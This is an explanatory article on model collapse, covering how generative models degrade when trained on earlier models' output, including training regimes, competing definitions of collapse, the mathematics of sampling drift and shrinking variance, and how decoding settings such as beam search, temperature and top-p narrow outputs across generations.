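# Model collapse experiments: what happens across generations when generative models train on their predecessors' output

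## How a training loop on generated data is set up and measured

Model collapse is a broad term for the deterioration of generative models (AI systems that produce text, images or other data) as each new model trains on output from earlier ones. Research on it began with two 2023 preprints. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues posted *The Curse of Recursion* in May, and in July Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported a similar decline in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. According to the survey *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), the term "model collapse" comes from the May preprint and the rival term "autophagy", meaning self-consumption, from the July one. The topic reached a wider audience in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of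 the May preprint.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar-looking experiments. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they build the training loop and what they count as deterioration.

### From data to model and back to data

A generative model is a probability distribution with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the usual formal setup, described by Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a dataset comes from an unknown distribution, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the model's distribution close to the unknown one. Sampling from the model means drawing new items at random according to the trained model's probabilities.

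A bell curve is the simplest example of a generative model. Given the heights of 1,000 adults, a researcher computes their average and variance (a measure of spread). Those two numbers are the fitted model, and a random number generator can use them to produce 1,000 artificial heights. A language model works on the same principle but has far more parameters. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the parameters to make the training text more probable. To generate text, the system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

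Model output gets into later training sets both by accident and by design. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which now contains generated material as well as human work. In the conference version of their paper, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) show that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains images from four earlier generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E. Developers also add synthetic data (data produced by a model) on purpose when real data are scarce or private, as in medical imaging.

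One full turn of the loop is a generation. It runs like this:

1. Start with real data, meaning data from the original source and from no model in the loop, and fit a first model to them.
2. Sample a synthetic dataset from that model, usually one as large as the real dataset.
3. Assemble the next training set from the synthetic data and whatever older data the design retains.
4. Fit a new model to that set and test it on real data that no model has trained on.
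5. Sample from the new model, and go back to step 3.

Papers number the generations differently. The model trained only on real data is model 0 in the *Nature* article and generation 1 in most other papers.

Real data can enter the loop through the starting model and the prompts. Alemohammad and colleagues train every model from scratch, whereas Shumailov and colleagues, in their language experiment, start each generation from a model already trained on a large text corpus and fine-tune it. Every generation therefore retains something from that corpus, so a fine-tuning loop never runs on synthetic data alone. To generate text, Shumailov and colleagues cut wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more. The prompts were therefore real text in every generation, even in the runs that kept none of it for training.

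### Which data the next model trains on

For step 3, Shumailov and colleagues write the next dataset as a weighted mixture:

next data = α × new model's output + β × previous generation's data + γ × original data

The three shares, α, β and γ, are never negative, sum to 1, and may change between generations. With α = 0.8, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, a training set of 1,000 items holds about 800 from the newest model, 100 from the data its predecessor used, and 100 from the original source.

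Setting α = 1 gives the regime called replace, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output and earlier data are discarded. All the mathematical results in the *Nature* article concern this case. The article originally gave the condition as α = γ = 0, which would make β = 1, so every generation would train on the same data and no model's output would be used. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) changed this to β = γ = 0 in *Author Correction*.

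Setting β = 0 and holding γ constant, for example at 0.1, gives a fixed mixture in which a tenth of every training set is real. Xie and Hu use the same scheme with a single mixing weight for the synthetic share. This scheme does not specify whether the real data are the same items each time or newly collected ones. Alemohammad and colleagues separate these cases into a "synthetic augmentation loop", which uses a fixed real dataset, and a "fresh data loop", which uses new real data in each generation. The distinction matters because a fixed dataset contains limited information about its source, however often the loop reuses it.

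In the accumulate regime, used in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), each model trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data produced so far. If every generation adds as many items as the original dataset had, the tenth model trains on ten equal parts, one of them real. The mixing formula can approximate this if its shares change each generation. For the tenth model, α is 1/10, β is 9/10, and γ is zero because the real items are already in the inherited data. The match is not exact because the formula draws a new dataset from the mixture every time, while the accumulate regime keeps the same items.

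Accumulate also gives later models more data than replace does, which makes comparing the two somewhat unfair. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the training set grows at the same pace but consists entirely of fresh output from the latest model. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) were concerned that computing budgets may not keep up with the growing dataset. In their accumulate-subsample regime, the dataset grows as before, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. The real share shrinks as it does under accumulate, but the number of real items each model trains on shrinks too. For a loop that starts with 1,000 real items and gains 1,000 synthetic ones per generation, the numbers are as follows.

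| Regime | Training set of the tenth model | Real items in it | Real items for the hundredth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed mixture, 10% real | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Accumulate | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accumulate-subsample | 1,000 | about 100 | about 10 |

### Test loss and perplexity

A loss measures how badly a model does on one item, and test loss is the average loss over held-out real data. Researchers test on real data even when the training data are wholly synthetic, because otherwise a model could score well by reproducing its predecessor's mistakes. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the field's vocabulary, uses the statistical term population risk for the expected loss over the whole real distribution.

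For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. At a perplexity of 34, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Meta's small language model OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2 before Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on the real text and 34 afterwards, or roughly 4.7 and 3.5 in cross-entropy. Results should be compared across generations on the same test set, because these levels also depend on the dataset. The smallest model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues starts at a cross-entropy of 1.82, a perplexity of about 6, mainly because its test text consists of simple children's stories.

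The *Nature* article also uses perplexity in the opposite direction, scoring later generations' text with the first model, which was trained on real text. A low value means that the first model assigns high probability to the later models' text. It does not measure how well the later models predict real text, and the two plots are easy to confuse.

Average test loss can change little even when a model gets much worse on rare cases, the tail of the distribution. If these cases make up 1% of the test data and the model's loss on them doubles from 5 to 10, test loss rises by only 0.05. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore define a separate tail risk, the expected loss on low-probability real data. Image researchers more often report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real images and rises as the two sets become less alike. They also report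 precision, which measures quality, and recall, which measures diversity.

### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that can build up over the generations. Statistical approximation error, which they consider the primary one, comes from finite samples and vanishes as the number of samples goes to infinity. Functional expressivity error comes from a limited model class. For example, a single bell curve cannot reproduce data with two humps, no matter how much data there is. Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training, for instance from the choice of objective or biases in stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters in small steps.

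These sources of error behave differently when the loop repeats. Expressivity error on its own is introduced only once. If a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, the synthetic data have one hump, and the next bell curve can fit them exactly. Finite samples introduce new error in every generation, and imperfect training can too, but the two kinds of error may accumulate differently.

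Sampling drift is random change between generations that comes from learning from a finite sample and has no preferred direction. If a model of heights has an average of 170 cm, 1,000 samples from it might average 170.2 cm. The next model learns that average, and later generations have no tendency to return to 170 cm.

Systematic bias is an error that pushes the same way in every generation. Alemohammad and colleagues introduce it deliberately by sampling from a bell curve with less than its fitted variance. If each round keeps 70% of the variance, about 17% remains after five rounds. Image generators and language models have comparable settings that improve quality but reduce variety. In language models, these settings are part of decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The *Nature* team's list of three error sources does not mention decoding, although the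 team generated its synthetic text with five-way beam search, a decoding method that keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so favours likely text in every generation.

A fixed point is a distribution that the loop reproduces once it gets there. Under replace, 1,000 identical heights form a fixed point, because the fitted variance is zero and every later sample repeats the same number. A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. The identical heights are not stable, because if one of them changes slightly, the loop will shrink to a single value again, but probably a different one. The fresh data loop of Alemohammad and colleagues looks more like the stable case, since it settled at the same distance from the real data whatever the size of the first model's training set.

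### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse in use. The publications often did not say explicitly which one they were using. Schaeffer and colleagues sort the definitions into three families. The numbering of the definitions follows their paper, which also lists definition 5 under the second family, apparently by mistake.

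| Family | Definition | Collapse has happened when |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss on real data | 1. Catastrophic increase | test loss worsens critically and rapidly (how much is critical often stays open) |
| | 2. Any increase | test loss is at all higher than with real data alone |
| | 3. Unbounded increase | test loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | 4. Collapsing variance | diversity shrinks towards zero and outputs towards a single point |
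| | 6. Lost or blurred modes | whole clusters of the real data vanish or run together |
| | 7. Lost tail | rare cases vanish while common ones survive |
| | 8. Hallucinated data | models produce items that the real distribution does not contain |
| Value of more data | 5. Changed scaling law | test loss no longer falls with added data as it does for real data |

One loop can meet some of these definitions and fail others. If test loss rises by a tenth and stays there, the loop has collapsed under definition 2 but not definition 3. If only the tail of the distribution disappears, definition 7 applies even though test loss hardly moves. Papers also switch between definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the 2023 Shumailov preprint states definitions 7 and 6, then proves a theorem about definition 3. In the preprint's language-model runs, test perplexity rose, fell back and levelled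 off at roughly 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this collapse under definition 8, but not under definitions 3, 6 or 7. A plateau above the starting level also meets definition 2.

The list reflects the judgement of a few readers, who concede that it may be incomplete. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had earlier counted at least four meanings, one of which, "collapse to uniformity", has no obvious counterpart among the eight.

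Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same plot. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a sequence of StyleGAN2 image generators on photographs of faces, keeping all the real photographs and adding synthetic images to a growing pool, a form of the "accumulate" design. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, FID, an error measure for generated images, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the plot and concluded that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it". Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse, with Alemohammad's group counting any increase in error and Gerstgrasser's counting only unbounded growth.

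That explanation seems mostly right, but it comes from one side of the dispute, since Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both the paper that disputed the plot and the paper that adjudicates the dispute. The explanation also oversimplifies the position of Alemohammad and colleagues, who called their result Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD) rather than model collapse. They define MAD as an expected distance from the real data that grows with each generation. A curve that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling meets that definition without diverging, but a curve that has gone flat no longer does. So the two teams also disagreed about what the error would do next, and the plot covers only a handful of generations. Running the loop for longer would provide evidence on that question, which agreeing on terminology would not.

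## What repeated resampling does to rare cases, variance and averages

Running a chain of image generators for a thousand generations is impractical, but some training loops are simple enough to solve mathematically for any number of generations. The simplest follow the replace regime and use a model that can fit its data perfectly. Finite sampling is then the only source of error, so these loops show the effect of sampling drift alone.

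### Words that a sample misses

A model of text that ignores word order is a table of words, each with its share of the training text. To generate new text, a program draws M words at random according to those shares, and the next model is the table of shares in the new text. Every word in the new text is therefore a copy of a randomly chosen word in the old one, and the program may copy some words several times and others not at all.

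A single draw misses a word of share q with probability 1 − q, so all M draws miss it with probability (1 − q)^M. For a word that makes up a thousandth of the text, and a new text of 1,000 words, that is about 37%. The chance of exactly one copy is also about 37%, of two about 18%, and of three or more about 8%. The average is still one copy, because the gains in some runs make up for the disappearances in others. Every word's expected share in the next generation likewise equals its present share. Rare words are at risk only because a word that drops out of the table can never return, while one that becomes more common can become rarer again.

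A table that gives a word zero probability has infinite cross-entropy on any real text containing that word, so losing a word can also make test loss infinite after one generation, even if the rest of the table has barely changed.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long words last. The answer depends mainly on how often the word occurred in the original text, and hardly at all on the length of the text. If it occurred λ times, the chance that it is still there after k generations is at least 1 − exp(−λg), where g lies between 1/k and 3/k. To get g exactly, one applies the function 1 − exp(−x) k times, starting from infinity. For large k the result is close to 2/k. When the word is rare and the text is long, the bound is nearly exact, and it gives these survival chances:

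| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The number of generations a word is expected to survive is thus roughly proportional to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, at least for relatively frequent words and for models that fit their data nearly as well as possible. Much of the vocabulary would still disappear quickly, because around half of the distinct words in most large collections of natural text occur only once, and few of those would last ten generations.

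The proof covers single words, but Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They started from wikitext2 and generated a million tokens per generation, and the bounds still closely matched the number of surviving items.

In n-gram models, text can deteriorate before any word disappears. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, fitted a model with a two-word context to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran the retraining loop for ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. When a pair of words is missing from the model's table, the model uses a shorter context. Rare pairs disappear early, so this happens more and more often, and the text becomes more generic even though every word may still be in the table. Riis offers the experiment as an illustration of his theorems and does not claim that large language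 models behave exactly like this.

### How the loop ends with one word

Shumailov and colleagues show that if the word-table loop runs forever, it will eventually be left with a single word, with probability 1. In every generation there is some chance, however small, that all M draws land on the same word. The table then has one entry with a share of 1, and every later text consists of that word repeated. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, because the process can enter it but never leave.

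A word's chance of being the one that survives equals its share of the original text. Its expected share stays the same from generation to generation, and because its final share is either 1 or 0, the expected final share is also its chance of surviving. A word that made up 3% of the original text takes over the whole text in 3% of runs and vanishes in the other 97%. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs of a loop with two outcomes, one of which had an original share of 20%, and drew 100 samples per generation. Every run ended with only one outcome left. On average, five of 25 such runs should end with the rarer one.

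The copying picture also gives the speed at which diversity falls. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two words drawn from the same model differ. Each draw picks a word from the M words in the model's training text. With probability 1/M, both draws pick the same position in that text, so the words match. Otherwise they pick two words that the previous model generated independently, and these differ with the previous generation's probability. On average, then, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation. With M = 1,000 it takes about 690 generations to halve, and with a million words it takes about 690,000. If all M words are different at the start, it takes about 2M generations on average until only one distinct word is left.

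Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early model collapse, in which a model begins to lose the tail of the distribution, from late model collapse, in which it ends up with a distribution that has little in common with the original. In the word loop, 37% of the words that occur once disappear in the first generation, however long the text is, whereas a single word takes over the text only after a number of generations comparable to the number of words in it. For a corpus of billions of tokens, only the loss of rare words matters in practice.

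### The same process in genetics

Population geneticists have known this process since around 1930 as the Wright–Fisher model. The model describes a population of fixed size in which each new generation consists of copies of randomly chosen members of the last one. No gene variant has an advantage over another, but variants still disappear by chance until one is left. Geneticists call the change genetic drift and the end state fixation. The two models are the same if words take the place of gene variants and the training text takes the place of the population.

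Riis proves the match for single words, and for a more general loop in which a fresh synthetic batch replaces only a fraction α of the public text in each round. If a word has share μ and the batch holds M tokens, the word's expected share after the round is still μ, and the variance of the change is α²μ(1 − μ)/M. The full replace regime is the case α = 1. If each round replaces only a tenth of the text, the batch is also a tenth of the size, so the variance per round is ten times smaller. Ten such rounds replace as much text as one full round, so the drift per replaced token is the same, though a word missing from one batch can survive in the text that the round left alone.

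*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), a paper about image generators, draws the same parallel with genetic drift and describes it as largely overlooked, which may be true of research on model collapse. Cognitive scientists had already applied it to human language. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, linked models of genetic drift to chains of people who learn word frequencies from one another. *Structural Drift* (2012) extends the idea to learners who pass on whole sequences with internal structure, as in the children's game of Telephone, where the changes also come from fluctuations in finite samples.

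Blythe (2011) argued for using neutral drift as a null model of language change, which means checking whether chance alone would have replaced one form with another before looking for other explanations. The same check seems useful for generative models. If sampling is the only cause of loss, the sample size and a word's original count determine how quickly the word should vanish. If a chain of trained networks loses words of that frequency much faster, something else is contributing, such as the decoding settings or the training procedure.

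### The shrinking variance of a bell curve

Images and measurements vary continuously, so theorists usually replace the word table with a bell curve, refitted in each generation to n numbers drawn from the previous curve. Theorem 3.1 in the *Nature* article covers this loop in one or more dimensions, with a fixed n and the usual unbiased estimates. The original data need not follow a bell curve, as long as they are not all identical. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1, and that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution grows without limit. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two bell curves in one dimension, its square is the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the standard deviations.

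When a program draws n numbers from a bell curve and computes an unbiased estimate of the variance, the result equals the curve's own variance times a random factor. This factor is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1, and its average is exactly 1. After t generations, the variance is the original variance times t independent factors of this kind. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the expected variance never changes.

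The variance still shrinks in a typical run, because a product of random factors that average 1 tends to fall below 1. At n = 100, the factor is usually about 14% above or below 1. A gain of 14% followed by a loss of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or about 98%. Over a long run, the trend depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which is close to −1/(n − 1), so after t generations the variance in a typical run has fallen to roughly exp(−t/(n − 1)) of its starting value. With 100 samples, that is about 36% after 100 generations. About a quarter of runs still have a larger variance than they started with by then, and a few have a much larger one, which keeps the average across runs unchanged.

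The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance, the one that makes the observed data most probable, divides by n where the unbiased estimate divides by n − 1, so it is slightly too low on average in each generation. At n = 100 the bias is 1% per generation. After 100 generations the expected variance is about 37% of the original, and the variance in a typical run is about 13%.

Suresh and colleagues bound the probability that the unbiased loop keeps its spread. If σ₀ is the original standard deviation, the chance that the fitted one still exceeds some small value ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)). With n = 100, this means at least 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. A typical run gets there in about 460. They acknowledge a gap between their bound and the exact time, but both grow in proportion to n. They also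 analysed a mixture of two equally weighted bell curves centred on −μ and +μ, using an approximate estimate. The spread of each curve shrinks to zero at about the same rate as before. The loop can't drop either curve, because the model always gives both equal weight. What a loop can lose therefore depends on the model as well as on the samples.

### The wandering average

In each generation, the average of the bell curve moves by a random step whose variance is the current variance divided by n, the number of samples. The steps have no preferred direction, so their variances add up. Since the expected variance never changes, the expected squared error of the average after t generations is t/n times the original variance. With n = 100, the expected squared error equals the original variance after 100 generations and five times that after 500.

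Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this is why the expected distance in Theorem 3.1 diverges. The tails of the curve disappear as its variance shrinks, but they contribute only a limited amount to the distance, because a standard deviation that shrinks to zero changes only by its original value. (The paper gives the limit of this contribution as zero. It is a positive constant, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.) Someone who knows that collapse destroys the tails could easily misread the theorem as a proof that losing the tails makes the error explode.

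In a single run, the average moves in steps proportional to the current standard deviation, so the steps shrink to zero as the standard deviation does. Suresh and colleagues prove that the average settles at a finite value in every run. The steps in a typical run have a total variance of about one original variance, so the average usually ends up around one original standard deviation from the truth. A larger n slows the process but hardly changes the distance. For adult heights with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, a typical loop would end with everyone the same height, a few centimetres above or below 170 cm.

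The *Nature* article summarizes its theorem as showing that the fitted curve diverges arbitrarily far from the original and also collapses to zero variance. Both statements are correct, but the collapse happens in each run, while the divergence is a property of the average over all possible runs. Rare runs dominate that average. In these runs, the variance happened to grow early, so the fitted curve's mean kept taking large steps for a long time. The divergence is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a single run.

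### One run or the average of many

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) centres on this problem. Its example is a bell curve with a known average, so that only the variance needs estimating, and the simulations cover 10,000 runs with 100 samples per generation. After 100 generations, about 10% of the runs had a variance below 5% of the original. After 500 generations, more than 70% did. The expected squared error of the variance, in units of the original variance squared, grows as (1 + 2/n)^t − 1, where n is the number of samples per generation and t is the number of generations. After 500 generations it is about 20,000. The simulated figure was over 12,000, and the largest variance in any run was over 10,000. A run with a variance of 10,000 has a squared error of about 100 million, which adds about 10,000 to the average over 10,000 runs, so most of the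 simulated error came from one run. The calculated value is higher, presumably because 10,000 runs are too few to include the most extreme cases.

Developers of large models run one chain and cannot average over thousands, so Xu and colleagues propose defining collapse in terms of probability. A loop collapses if, for some fixed distance δ, the probability that the model ends up at least δ away from the truth tends to 1. The number of generations goes to infinity first, and then the number of real samples. The order matters because, for any fixed number of generations, a large enough sample keeps the model as close to the truth as one likes. Letting the generations run forever is the right way to ask whether a loop is sound in principle, but for a chain of five or ten models trained on billions of tokens, the theory predicts very little drift in common items and in averages.

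A step in the random walk can also lead back towards the truth by luck. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n real numbers, and the second estimates it from n numbers drawn from the first. The second estimate will be more accurate about 35% of the time. Xu and colleagues derive the probability of such improvements for longer chains and for a broad class of models. Improvement becomes harder as the chain goes on, but because luck can move a model either way, a single short run that gets better or worse is weak evidence about a loop.

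The main result of Xu and colleagues concerns how fast the sample size must grow to stop the drift. If the variance of the bell curve is fixed at its true value and the sample size stays constant, the average keeps drifting and its expected error grows without limit. Suppose instead that the original dataset held n samples and generation t draws c times as many, with c rising with t. The squared error after endless generations is then 1/n times (1 + the sum of all the 1/c). If c doubles each time, that comes to 2/n, only twice the error of the first model. Slower growth is also enough, because any power of t above 1, such as t to the power 1.1, keeps the sum finite. With growth as t², the final error is about 2.6/n, but the hundredth generation needs 10,000 times as many samples as the first.

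Bias makes the requirement stricter. Xu and colleagues consider an estimate that is always too high by 1/√n, about as large as the ordinary random error. Random errors partly cancel across generations, but errors in the same direction add up in full, so the samples must grow faster than t² to prevent collapse.

All these schedules assume the replace regime. Keeping the old data changes the calculation, as the accumulate regime will show.

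### Learners who start with a prior

Cognitive scientists have a theory of such chains, called iterated learning, that is older than generative AI and predicts a different outcome. Each learner sees data produced by the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates data for the next. The theory was meant to explain why human languages share so many features. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners who reason by Bayes' rule. They all start with the same prior, which gives a probability for each possible language. Each learner updates the prior to a posterior after seeing some data, then picks a language at random according to the posterior.

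Griffiths and Kalish prove that, over successive generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to the prior probability of that language, whatever the first learner heard.

To see why, suppose that a learner's language is drawn from the prior. The learner produces data, and the next learner infers a language from them by Bayes' rule. The posterior is by definition the distribution of the language that produced the data, so a language sampled from it also follows the prior. The distribution of languages in the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, provided that every language can eventually lead to every other. Intuitively, this is because the first dataset enters the chain only once, while the prior has an effect in every generation.

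Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages. To work through their example with illustrative numbers, suppose the prior gives language A 70% and language B 30%, and each learner hears a single utterance, which points to the right language 90% of the time. A learner taught by a speaker of A ends up with B about 12% of the time, and one taught by a speaker of B ends up with A about 28% of the time. The chain settles where these two flows balance, with a probability of 28/(28 + 12), or 70%, for A. If the first speaker used B, the chance of A is about 65% after five generations and almost 70% after ten. More data per learner would slow the convergence but would not change the final probabilities.

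The process converges to a distribution over runs. An individual chain keeps switching between A and B, spending about 70% of its time on A. Sampling noise causes this switching, whereas in the word-table loop it destroys diversity.

The two theories make different predictions because the word table has no prior. It gives each word exactly the share it had in the data, so a word missing from the data gets zero. Griffiths and Kalish call an absorbing state a sink, and they note that a chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, with probabilities that depend on where it started. In the word loop, every text made up of one repeated word is a sink, so each word's chance of being the survivor depends on its original share.

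Even a weak prior removes the sinks. A lost word can return because the prior keeps its probability above zero. In genetic terms the prior acts like mutation, which brings back variants that drift has removed. The prior also changes a word's expected share. If each learner treats the prior as ten extra observations on top of 1,000 sampled words, the prior has only 1% of the weight in any one generation. But it always pulls the same way, and after 70 generations the expected share has moved halfway from its original value to the one the prior gives it.

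Neural language models seem closer to this second case than to the word table. They normally give every token some positive probability, so a word that is missing from one generation's text can still turn up in a later one. How often it does depends on the network's tendencies in the absence of evidence, which come from sources such as its architecture, training procedure and any earlier training, rather than on the sampled text.

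The theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary training, though. It assumes learners who pick a hypothesis at random from their posterior, whereas ordinary training looks for the one set of parameters that fits best. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis, and found that the outcome depends on both the prior and how much data passes between generations. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to estimate a language model's prior, warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. If that gap is ignored, the chain may degenerate and forget the true distribution.

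As a chain of learners converges to the prior through training sessions of fixed length, it gradually forgets whatever the first learner knew. In one simple model of language, with n possible languages, the chain stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that slowly lengthening the sessions prevents this forgetting. Xu and colleagues apply the same remedy to a different kind of learner by using growing samples.

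Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence and do not claim a mathematical equivalence. They fine-tuned the models for ten generations on 50,000 generated passages each time, restarting from the same base model so that every learner began with the same prior. If such a chain converges to something like a prior, its starting data should stop mattering, so they compared a chain that began with ordinary text with one that began with artificial, perfectly regular text. They measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar forms, using a correlation where higher means more systematic. The ordinary chain's score rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. The regular chain's score started at 0.52, reached 0.54 and fell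 to 0.33.

The two chains ended close together, which fits the prediction. But both were well below their peaks at generation 10, and these figures don't show that either had levelled off. Guo and colleagues also generated the text with settings that favour likely words: a temperature of 0.8 and a cut-off that drops the least likely 5% of the probability at each step. These settings systematically bias the output, so the convergence may reflect the decoding as much as any tendency of the base model.

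## Neural networks trained only on their predecessors' output

In the loops of the previous section, chance was the only source of error, and it changed anything common slowly. Trained networks add other errors, several of which push in the same direction in every generation. The first experiments, in 2023 and 2024, used models that were small even then, and later researchers have disputed some of the conclusions. This section starts with these experiments because much of the later work borrows their design.

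### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, for their language-model experiments. Each fine-tuned model generated continuations of the wikitext2 blocks, and these became the next model's training set, equal in size to the original. A model that made no errors would have reproduced wikitext2. The team ran each chain of models five times with different random seeds.

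Each generation started from a base model rather than from its predecessor's weights. Shumailov and colleagues used as the base whichever model had done best on wikitext2's real validation text. They note that this makes the test mild, and that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

In the first arm, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and the training sets after the first model's contained no original text. The article reports "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If these points are added to the first model's 34, later generations had a perplexity of about 54 to 62, or 59% to 82% above the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues read a plateau of 12.5% to 50% above the first model from the preprint's plot, which would be roughly 38 to 51. The phrase could also mean a rise from 20 to 28, a 40% increase that fits their range but is inconsistent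 with a first model at 34. On any of these readings, the later models kept much of the improvement from fine-tuning, since the base model had started at 115.

A plateau is plausible for this design because every generation starts from the same base model and continues the same real prompts. Errors can pass down only through the generated text and can't build up in the weights.

In the second arm, the team mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, and performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the decline was small.

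Shumailov and colleagues also scored the generated text with the first model. Over the generations, more and more of the text consisted of sequences that the first model rated as highly probable, but a longer tail of very improbable sequences also appeared. The team concluded that the models were forgetting improbable events and adding errors of their own. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the models added errors, but not that they forgot improbable events. The scores can't show whether the models forgot them, because they measure only the text that the models generate. A model may stop writing about a subject and still predict real text about it fairly well. Only test loss on rare real passages would show whether the models can still predict them.

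The best-known example from the article starts with a passage about who designed medieval church towers. Model 0 continues with Revival architecture and mentions an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Model 1 puts a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Model 5 lists 24 languages into which something has been translated, and model 9 lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. One example is weak evidence, and model 0, which was trained on real text, already made factual errors. But the lists in the later outputs are typical of language models' known tendency to repeat themselves.

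To check whether repetition was causing the decline, the team ran the loop again with a penalty of 2.0 on repeated text. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, so the chain can deteriorate without repeated phrases. The test doesn't rule out the decoding method as a cause, however, because a repetition penalty also distorts the model's own probabilities in every generation, only in a different direction. The natural comparison would be a chain that samples each token with the probability the model gives it.

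### What decoding does in a single generation

The theorems of Shumailov and colleagues assume faithful sampling from the fitted model. Their language experiment instead used beam search, which in its standard form does no random sampling, so the same model and prompt always give the same text.

Suppose a model ends a certain kind of sentence with "rain" 60% of the time and "snow" 40% of the time. Sampling 1,000 such sentences from the model gives about 600 that end in "rain" and 400 that end in "snow", give or take 15. Beam search gives 1,000 that end in "rain", so a model trained on them learns that "snow" almost never appears there. Generating more sentences would reduce the random error from sampling, but it would not bring "snow" back into the beam search output.

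Lowering the temperature has a milder version of the same effect. Temperature is a setting T that changes the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, and below 1 the likely tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely ones. If each new model reproduces the probabilities in its training text exactly, the effects multiply, so five generations at T = 0.8 are equivalent to one generation at about T = 0.33. For four tokens that could follow the same words, the shares develop like this at T = 0.8:

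| Share in the real text | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 81% | 99% |
| 30% | 29% | 17% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 12% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 3% | 0.07% | under 0.001% |

The table is calculated for unlimited samples, so it excludes sampling drift. The chance that two tokens drawn from the model differ halves in five generations. With a million samples per generation, sampling drift alone would take about 690,000 generations to halve it. The endpoint also differs, because at a low temperature the most common token is always the one that remains.

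Truncation removes the tail completely. Top-p sampling, the usual form, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and gives all the others a probability of zero. With p = 0.9, the 5% token in the example disappears in the first generation. The other three then have shares of about 53%, 32% and 16%, and the next round of truncation keeps all of them. Repeated truncation stops removing tokens once the least likely remaining token has a share of more than 1 − p. At p = 0.95, fewer than 20 tokens can then remain at any point in a text. Truncation therefore does most of its damage early, while low temperature keeps narrowing the distribution until one token is left.

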